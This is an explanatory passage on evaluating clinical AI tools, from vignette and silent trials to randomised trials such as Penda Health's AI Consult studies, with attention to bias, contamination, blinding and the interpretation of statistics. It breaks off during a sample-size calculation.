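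Physicians had reason to pay attention to the citations, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found support and 66% of the others. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

The study used only 23 cases and did not vary the citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a passage supported it. Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that pair right and wrong answers with sources that support the answer, sources that only match its topic, sources that contradict it, or no sources.

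The overall gain is also hard to interpret. No group used an ordinary search engine or reconsidered their answers without a tool, and the questions came only from the 45% for which the system classified the evidence it found as sufficient. The physicians had to check every passage before they could revise an answer, which a busy doctor might not do.

### Searching for similar images

Radiologists can also search with an image. They mark a suspicious area on a scan, and the software finds past scans that look similar and have a known diagnosis. Few studies have tested whether this helps. *Mind the gap*, a review of the field by Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026), states that no such commercial system exists for clinical radiology.

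Some studies measure only the results of the search, not whether they help radiologists make better diagnoses. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists rated how closely the retrieved chest scans resembled the original, and gave about 65% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5.

*Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) tested an image search tool with eight radiologists and 108 CT scans, nearly all from patients with diseases that affect large areas of the lung. Each radiologist read 27 scans with their usual resources and, about a year later, 27 different scans with those resources plus the search tool. Accuracy was 44.9% without the tool and 46.7% with it. The paper's summary gives a larger difference, 34.7% against 42.2%, but those figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist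 looked something up.

Reading time fell by 31% after statistical adjustment, but the tool may not have caused all of that drop. Even when radiologists looked nothing up, and so did not use the tool, their average time fell from 186 seconds to 115. By the second round, they had another year of experience and knew how the study worked. They may also have skipped looking things up mainly when a scan was easy. A fairer test would have given half of the radiologists the tool in the first round.

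Other studies found much larger gains. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, three novices diagnosed 18%, 28% and 44% of 50 lung scans correctly without help. Two months later, they got 84%, 82% and 90% of the same scans right using the tool. Memory is unlikely to explain such a large improvement, especially as nobody had told them the answers. But the tool also included a textbook and let them narrow the search with clinical information. The radiologists in the 2022 study, by contrast, could use books and the internet even without the tool, which may be why it added so little to their accuracy.

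There is less evidence from experienced readers. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* had two residents and one expert read scans from 28 patients. Accuracy was 53.6% with image search and 35.7% without it, a difference the paper describes only as a trend. Spada and colleagues also list a study in which 36 radiologists classified masses around the eye more accurately when they could look at similar cases.

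### Older and newer models

Most of the language models in these trials are now several generations old. By 2026, physicians were comparing answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning and 89% on management, compared with 74% and 34% for physicians. GPT-4 had scored 92% and 44% in the trials described above, so scores improved much more on management than on diagnosis.

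A better model helps a physician only if the physician uses what it adds. The table shows how much of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI alone closed when physicians used the AI. The trial with published case puzzles comes from the same list.

| Task | Model | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary chatbot | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
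| Published case puzzles | PaLM 2, adapted for medicine | 44% | 52% | 59% | 50% |
| Skin questions, with citations | Llama-4 Scout | 71% | 83% | About 86% | About 75% |
| Diagnosis, merged opinions, AI first | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 85% | 87% to 90% | 67% to 83% |
| Management, ordinary chatbot | GPT-4 | 36% | 43% | 44% | 91% |

The shares are rough because the trials were small and used different rubrics. But GPT-4 appears in both the top and bottom rows, so model quality can't explain the whole range. The task and how physicians used the model must matter too. None of these trials shows what share physicians would gain from a model as strong as o1 or its successors. In the trial with members of the public, the models could already identify 95% of the conditions, so more medical knowledge would have helped very little. A newer model might still help those users if it asked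 better questions.

A vignette also leaves out part of the doctor's work, because someone has already asked the right questions and written down the answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by testing a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while physicians questioned a simulated patient. Real records are also messier than vignettes, but o1 did well on them. In 76 emergency department cases, it gave the exact diagnosis or a close one at triage 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians. It worked alone, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether physicians in that department would have done better with its help.

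## Testing in live care before a randomised trial

Even a good vignette trial can't show whether an AI will work with the data, staff and interruptions of a particular hospital. A hospital can learn a good deal about this before randomising patients. It can first run the AI on current patients without showing anyone the output (silent running), then let a few supervised clinicians use it, then introduce it more widely and compare results between dates or sites. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends silent running and then early clinical use before a randomised trial.

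### Silent running

In a silent trial, the AI makes predictions about patients as their data arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that, unlike a test on old records, a silent trial shows whether the data reach the software in time, how often some are missing, and whether staff could cope with the number of alerts. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) points out that a hospital can also use the results to choose its threshold.

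In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. They had trained a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients seen between August and December 2020. The model flagged every kidney in these new patients.

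The new patients were younger, and the balance of left and right kidneys had changed, but adjusting for both raised the AUC to only 0.51. The main problem was that the model had learned from JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84. They then retrained the model with these images included and ran a second silent trial on other patients, where the AUC was about 0.91. The second trial is better evidence because the researchers had used the first to find and fix the fault.

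Silent trials can still make an AI look more useful than it is. If the software flags a patient whom doctors are already treating, the flag counts as correct but would have changed nothing. The reference standard also depends on ordinary care. In the kidney study, it was whether the child had surgery, so flagging a child who needed an operation but hadn't yet had one would count as a false alarm. A silent trial also can't show what clinicians would do with the output.

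Researchers don't yet agree on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found wide variation in methods and a lack of clear guidance. The CANAIRI project is drafting guidance. The project's leader wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the magazine mivision.

### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals have started using software without first testing it on their own patients. The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, an electronic health records company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

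Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital, the AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 6,971 admissions, and 88% of these were false alarms. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other two thirds. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843, so the model flagged 38 admissions for every septic patient it found whose treatment was late.

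Epic's figure was higher partly because the company had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. As in the earlier blood-culture example, the model was credited with detecting what doctors already suspected. It also used antibiotic orders as an input. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted.

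*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs at other hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

A tool with a disappointing AUC may still be useful. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, first ran the Epic score in the background, according to a presentation from the Ohio Hospital Association (2021). It then randomised emergency patients to have the alerts shown or silenced. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that, among the 598 patients analysed, those whose alerts were shown got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, told Case Western Reserve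 University that the disappointing validations had tested the score in isolation, whereas his hospital used it to support a team.

This is a fair point, since a mediocre warning may help if someone checks it quickly. But the trial was small, took place at one hospital and ended early because the results were good, according to an interview with Epic's director of nursing in Healthcare IT News, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overestimate the benefit. The alerts also went to pharmacists, so another hospital might not get the same result just by switching on the software.

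Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

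| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flags that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of cases. The 60% also excludes patients without a blood count who became septic in their first hour, because the model isn't reliable for them. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of the total (0.6 × 0.7).

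The new version's alerts were live during this study, which could have inflated its measured accuracy. A patient counted as septic only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order them for someone with organ failure from another cause, the patient would be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues reply that the old version's alerts had been live before the switch and that the sepsis rate didn't change when the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. However, the old version ran silently during the study, so any distortion would have favoured the new one. The hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so they couldn't silence both versions for a fairer test.

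### Small supervised use

After a silent trial, a few clinicians can start using the AI while researchers watch what happens. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers this stage. Researchers following it should describe the setting, the users, how the AI fits into clinicians' work, how they interact with it, and any safety problems. As with STARD-AI, a study can follow the guideline and still be poorly designed.

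The most useful results at this stage are often simple counts. For example, when two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a sepsis model called COMPOSER, nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. They dismissed only 5.9% without giving a response, and in more than half of cases they said they would tell a doctor immediately. If nurses had ignored most of the alerts, running a large trial before finding out why would have wasted money.

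Results from small studies can be too optimistic because the first users are often volunteers who like the technology, and the people who built it are nearby to help. Small studies also can't rule out rare harms. If none of 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%. And they can't show whether patients do better, since there may be no comparison group.

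### Comparing dates and sites

The San Diego hospitals also compared deaths before and after they introduced COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool was associated with a fall of 1.9 percentage points in deaths among patients with sepsis (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), though the raw figures are less impressive.

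| | Before (705 days) | After (145 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5,065 | 1,152 |
| Patients with sepsis per day | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Deaths per day | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The death rate fell by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The other 1.1 points of the reported benefit come from a statistical model, which predicted that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. A rise is plausible because the second period ran from December to April, and the model allowed for the season and for how ill the patients were. But more than half of the benefit depends on that prediction being right.

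The number of deaths per day hardly changed. More patients may have had sepsis in winter, and a larger share of them survived. The alerts may instead have led doctors to test and treat milder cases, which would then count as sepsis and lower the death rate without saving anyone. Patients' average severity was similar in both periods, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

Boussina and colleagues also found that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse said she would notify a doctor. For one typical patient, their model predicts a wait of 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse had said she didn't suspect an infection. The difference is weak evidence that the software sped up treatment, because nurses call the doctor for patients who look infected, and those patients would get antibiotics sooner anyway. The same problem arises whenever researchers compare clinicians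 who chose to use a tool with those who didn't, or compare the patients they used it for with other patients.

Comparing hospitals with and without the AI avoids mistaking changes over time for its effect, but hospitals that buy new software early may also have more staff or better equipment. It is better to compare how outcomes change over the same period in both groups. If the death rate falls by 2 percentage points at hospitals that adopt the AI and by 1.5 points at hospitals that don't, the AI's estimated effect is a reduction of about half a point, assuming that both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. This comparison wasn't possible for COMPOSER because all the emergency departments in its evaluation started using it. It is possible when the introduction is staggered, as it was for the pulmonary embolism software.

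### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Comparisons of this kind eventually cast doubt on computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms for the radiologist to check. Most American breast screening had already adopted it. The FDA approved the first system in 1998.

The early evidence came mostly from old mammograms. *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues, 2000) looked at earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer. A panel of radiologists judged that 115 of the cancers had been visible enough to justify recalling the woman. CAD marked 77% of them, but radiologists would have had to pick those marks out from many more false ones.

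A study in live care was also encouraging. Freer and Ulissey (2001), in *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*, read 12,860 mammograms first without CAD and then with it. The number of cancers found rose from 41 to 49, and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. But the study took place at only one centre, and the radiologists knew during the first reading that a second would follow. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

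Two much larger studies then found no gain. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. These are the results at the seven:

| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
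| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The loss of specificity was statistically significant, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. The gain in sensitivity was not significant, but cancer is so rare in screening that a real gain of this size could have failed to reach significance. Defenders of CAD could also argue that the radiologists were still learning to use it and that film mammograms were going out of date.

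Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) largely answered both objections in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way.

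Better radiologists may have worked at the places without CAD, which would have hidden a benefit. To check, Lehman and colleagues looked at radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, and found that their sensitivity was lower with it. That comparison controls for differences in skill between radiologists, but not for differences between the patients or clinics they saw with and without CAD. The evidence that CAD made radiologists worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that it didn't noticeably help them. CAD was also much less accurate than current AI, so newer products won't necessarily fail too, but its failure is a reason to measure their effect before nearly every clinic has bought them.

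### Language-model feedback in two Nigerian clinics

Studies in live care also need a way to judge whether the care was good. In many of them, doctors judge this by reading the records afterwards, as they did in an earlier study at Penda Health in Kenya. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two others on the same clinic visits.

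The study took place at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025, and included 660 patient visits. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often provide most of the care where doctors are scarce. The health worker wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. The patient then saw a physician, who examined them independently and treated them, so the model's advice did not affect their care.

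Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. After seeing the results, the physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. During the opening weeks, a software error always put the original plan first, so the analysis of physicians' ratings uses only about 450 later visits.

After seeing the model's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw little difference between the original and revised plans. They found a treatment error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that rate by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The revised plans left out a needed medicine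 slightly less often (a drop of 2.5 percentage points from 38%), but they included more useless tests. In about half of the visits, the physician thought the two plans would do equal harm.

The laboratory results were no more encouraging. The table shows how many of the patients who tested positive would have had the right test under each plan.

| | Positive patients | Original plan | Revised plan | Physician's own plan |
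|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The feedback led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. The one malaria case lost was due to a health worker misunderstanding the model's advice to make sure that the test was positive before treating. The health worker deleted the test but kept the drug. The feedback didn't significantly change how often patients would have received the wrong treatment for the three conditions, but with so few positive patients, the study couldn't rule out a modest improvement.

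Three academic physicians from Kano reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, and two of them rated each case. The next table compares their ratings with the on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients. Changes are in percentage points.

| | Academics: original plan | Change with feedback | On-site physicians: original plan | Change with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 63% | −15.8 | 93% | −3.6 |
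| Short-term harm | 50% | −12.5 | 91% | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8.4 | 47% | −6.5 |

All three changes in the academics' ratings were statistically significant, but none of the changes in the on-site physicians' ratings were. If Abaluck and colleagues had used only the academics' ratings, as many studies do, they would have concluded that the feedback clearly improved care.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, partly because the two groups' estimates for long-term harm are close. The researchers also chose these 59 patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the on-site averages partly reflect that selection. The on-site physicians' ratings of all 450 or so patients don't have this problem and still show almost no improvement.

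Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The model often recommended treating it, even though it had been instructed that this was a low priority, and the academics rated this advice higher than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have been right, since untreated high blood pressure can cause strokes years later. Or the on-site physicians may have known from talking to them that these patients had come about something else and were unlikely to keep taking the pills.

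A reviewer who has only the record can't make that second judgement. The record also contains only what the health worker asked about and wrote down, so any symptom she missed is unavailable to both the model and the reviewer. The model's plan can then match the note but be wrong for the patient. The academics in Kano had more information than most reviewers, because they could also read the physician's notes and the test results.

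Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the missing information mattered by giving the model the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. The model's advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from them. In the original experiment, 53% of the model's suggested changes would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

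These figures treat the physician's plan as correct, which it sometimes wasn't. The physicians ordered a blood test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, no more than the health workers had. They had seen the laboratory results by the time they rated the plans, but most other conditions had no laboratory results available. They also rated each plan against their own diagnosis, so good advice they hadn't thought of could count as an error. The blinding was also imperfect, as physicians who guessed which plan was the revised one were right 58% of the time. They tended to rate a plan more highly if they thought the model had helped with it, but adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

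The academics thought the on-site physician had made a serious error in only 2 of the 59 cases. But their ratings of individual plans often conflicted with the physicians'. The two groups agreed on whether a plan would cause short-term harm barely more often than expected by chance. Following the patients for longer could settle some of these disputes, for instance by showing whether those with high blood pressure took the drugs and whether their blood pressure fell. That would require a study in which the model's advice changed the patients' treatment.

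## Designing a randomised trial

To find out whether an AI makes patients healthier, researchers have to let its advice change treatment for some patients and not others, chosen at random. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has taken part in two such studies of a language-model tool called AI Consult. One found clear benefits and the other didn't, and much of the difference comes from their designs.

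Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of Penda's care. While an officer fills in a patient's record, AI Consult sends it to GPT-4o. The model returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge. The officer can always keep the original decision.

### The 2025 study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, so clinicians' enthusiasm for AI didn't determine who got it. To count errors, 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. In the main study period, which began in March, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with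 AI Consult (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

The assignment was sound, but the scoring was weaker. AI Consult prompts clinicians for missing details, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Raters may judge the same care more favourably when the note is fuller, a problem that also affects other studies scored from records. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, but fuller notes could explain part of that even if clinicians asked the same questions. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly beyond chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, selected the raters, paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

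About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

### What differs between the arms

The groups in a trial are called arms, and the result measures the effect of everything that differs between them. In the 2025 study, the AI group received coaching and feedback as well as the software. Penda also ran the tool, AI Consult, on the control group's records but hid the alerts from those clinicians. During the first month, red alerts went unresolved almost as often in the AI group as in the control group. Managers then began coaching the AI group and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group.

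Treatment errors were 4% lower with AI Consult in the first month, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 13% lower after coaching began. The 13% reduction therefore reflects AI Consult plus coaching, and a clinic that only installed the software might gain less. Coaching both arms on the same common mistakes would have helped isolate the AI's effect.

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), is a trial that enrolled patients at 16 Penda clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it. This time, clinicians had no extra incentive to follow the advice, so the trial came closer to testing the software alone.

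A trial report also has to describe the AI precisely. The CONSORT-AI reporting guideline (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. They include the version of the algorithm, how the researchers handled poor or missing input data, how the output contributed to decisions, and any analysis of the AI's errors. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that 65 trials reported a median of 90% of the guideline's items, but many left out the algorithm's version.

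The model version matters because a developer can replace a model during a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the same version from the start. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI and reported using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. But enrolment began in April, so either the model changed during the trial or a reported date is wrong.

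### Patients, clinicians or clinics

Randomising individual patients gives the most precise result for a given number of patients. But clinicians can't forget what they have learned from the AI when they treat a patient in the control arm. *Effect of a Computer-Based Decision Support Intervention on Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening* adds that physicians can become confused and irritated when software gives different advice for similar patients.

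In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45% to 50% in the control group, which suggests that clinicians using the AI had learned to avoid mistakes before it pointed them out. If Penda had randomised patients, the control patients would have benefited from this learning too. Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomised the clinicians, with 52 using AI Consult and 51 working without it.

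Some trials have to randomise whole clinics. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* randomised 19 British practices because installing the software made it available to every clinician in a practice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes another reason, which is competition for limited resources. If an AI leads half of a hospital's doctors to order more scans, the other doctors' patients may wait longer, which would make the AI look better than it is. Where a whole department shares one system, researchers can also randomise days, switching the AI on for some and off for others.

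Researchers can also measure how much the AI affects control patients. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a trial of a chatbot for patients, two thirds of the physicians saw some patients who had the chatbot and some who didn't, while the other third saw only patients without it. If the patients without the chatbot differed between these two groups of physicians, that would suggest that physicians had changed how they worked.

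### Contamination

Contamination occurs when the control arm gets some of the AI's benefit. At Penda, only clinicians in the AI arm could open AI Consult from their accounts, except in 45 cases when a configuration error gave control clinicians access. The researchers also left out 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both arms.

Other ways that AI could influence the control arm were harder to block. Clinicians in both arms worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other. In the 2025 study, one clinician said that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". That study ended only four days before the trial began, so if the trial assigned clinicians afresh, about half of its control arm may have just had up to 11 weeks of practice with AI Consult. Control clinicians could also use their normal sources of information, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled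 Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in a control group may use AI models without permission. All of this would make the arms more alike and hide some of any real benefit.

### Blinding

The clinicians necessarily knew whether they had AI Consult, but the patients and the research assistants who telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit did not. Two of six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported problem, without knowing which arm the patient was in, and decided whether it counted as a treatment failure. A third physician settled any remaining disagreement.

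Blinding is harder when physicians rate notes. Clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so a rater who didn't know which trial arm a note came from could still be giving credit for text the model wrote.

### The primary outcome

Researchers choose one primary outcome in advance so that they can't later pick whichever measure looks best. In this trial, it was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. This outcome measures patients' health much more directly than a rating of the notes does. The researchers lost touch with only 90 of 9,702 patients.

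The outcome still has weaknesses. Fourteen days is too short to show most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves. Better care can also send patients back to a clinic. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they wanted. If AI Consult leads a clinician to withhold an unnecessary antibiotic, a dissatisfied patient who comes back with the same cough may count as a treatment failure.

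### Superiority and non-inferiority

A superiority trial tests whether care is better with the AI. A non-inferiority trial tests whether care with the AI is at most slightly worse, which makes sense when the AI has another advantage, such as saving staff time. Mammography trials have used this design to test AI that reduces radiologists' work. The researchers must decide beforehand how much worse would be acceptable, a limit called the non-inferiority margin.

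Suppose 2.0% of patients have a treatment failure without AI, and a clinic would accept up to 2.5% in return for shorter visits. The non-inferiority margin is then 0.5 percentage points, or 5 extra failures per 1,000 patients. The AI is non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for the difference in failure rates lies below that margin. A margin of 1 point would need about a quarter as many patients, but it would allow failures to rise by half, to 3.0%.

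A superiority trial that finds no significant difference has not shown non-inferiority, because its confidence interval may include serious harm. Contamination brings the results of the two arms closer together, and so do clinicians who ignore the AI. Both therefore make superiority harder to show and non-inferiority easier.

Agweyu and colleagues designed a superiority trial and set no non-inferiority margin for safety. Among the patients they analysed, 14 in the AI arm and 17 in the control arm died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out a large increase in these events. The researchers call the AI "safe" in the paper's summary, but write in the discussion that the trial provides little information about rare harms.

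### The results

After withdrawals, 9,691 patients remained in the trial, and the main analysis covered 9,347 of them.

| | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Higher rating for the diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Higher rating for the treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

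The better ratings, based on 2,000 visits, didn't come with clear changes in the care that the trial measured directly. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI arm and 46% in the control arm received correct antibiotic treatment, which could mean no antibiotics. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were also slightly less common with AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 315 fever patients, the trial could have missed a modest improvement in prescribing. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI, while the model cost 4 cents, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

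Clinicians often acted on only part of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the AI's advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Only 427 alerts were followed fully or not at all, so the experts must have considered the decision unjustified in at least 289 of the 573 cases where clinicians partly followed the advice. This may help explain why good advice had so little measurable effect.

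### Crude and adjusted results

The crude result is slightly worse with AI, at 2.2% against 2.0%, yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 means that the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower. This can happen when one arm has more patients from clinics where failures are common. These invented figures show how:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
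| Clinic Y | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 48 of 1,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 35 of 2,000 (1.8%) | 52 of 2,000 (2.6%) |

The AI cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but its overall failure rate looks worse because most of its patients came from clinic Y. The real trial had large imbalances of this kind. Penda's Pipeline clinic had 90 patients in the AI arm and 585 in the control arm, while Zimmerman had 1,088 and 401. Splitting the clinicians evenly within each clinic, as Penda did in 2025, would probably have prevented much of this imbalance.

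The adjustment also allowed for differences between clinicians, which can change the estimated effect. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* explains that the average effect across patients can differ from the average across clinicians, for instance if the AI helps less when a clinician sees many patients. When the two differ, models like the one used in this trial can give biased estimates of both. In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, different analyses of a single trial gave odds ratios from 1.38 to 1.83.

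The adjusted figure is more credible than the crude one because the clinics were so unbalanced, but it depends heavily on the statistical model. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) is misleading because it reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" without mentioning that the AI arm had more failures. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is weaker support than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

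Even if the model is right, the result is inconclusive. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevents 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to 1 caused. This is good evidence against a large increase in treatment failures, but it is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or no benefit. The paper's statement that the AI "did not reduce treatment failure" is therefore too strong.

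### Sample size

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They write that failures were rarer than expected, but the control arm's rate was 2.0%, the same as they had planned for. The problem was the assumption that AI Consult might halve that rate. The 2025 study found only 13% fewer treatment errors, though it was still running when PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) announced the trial.

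For 80% power, the number of patients needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

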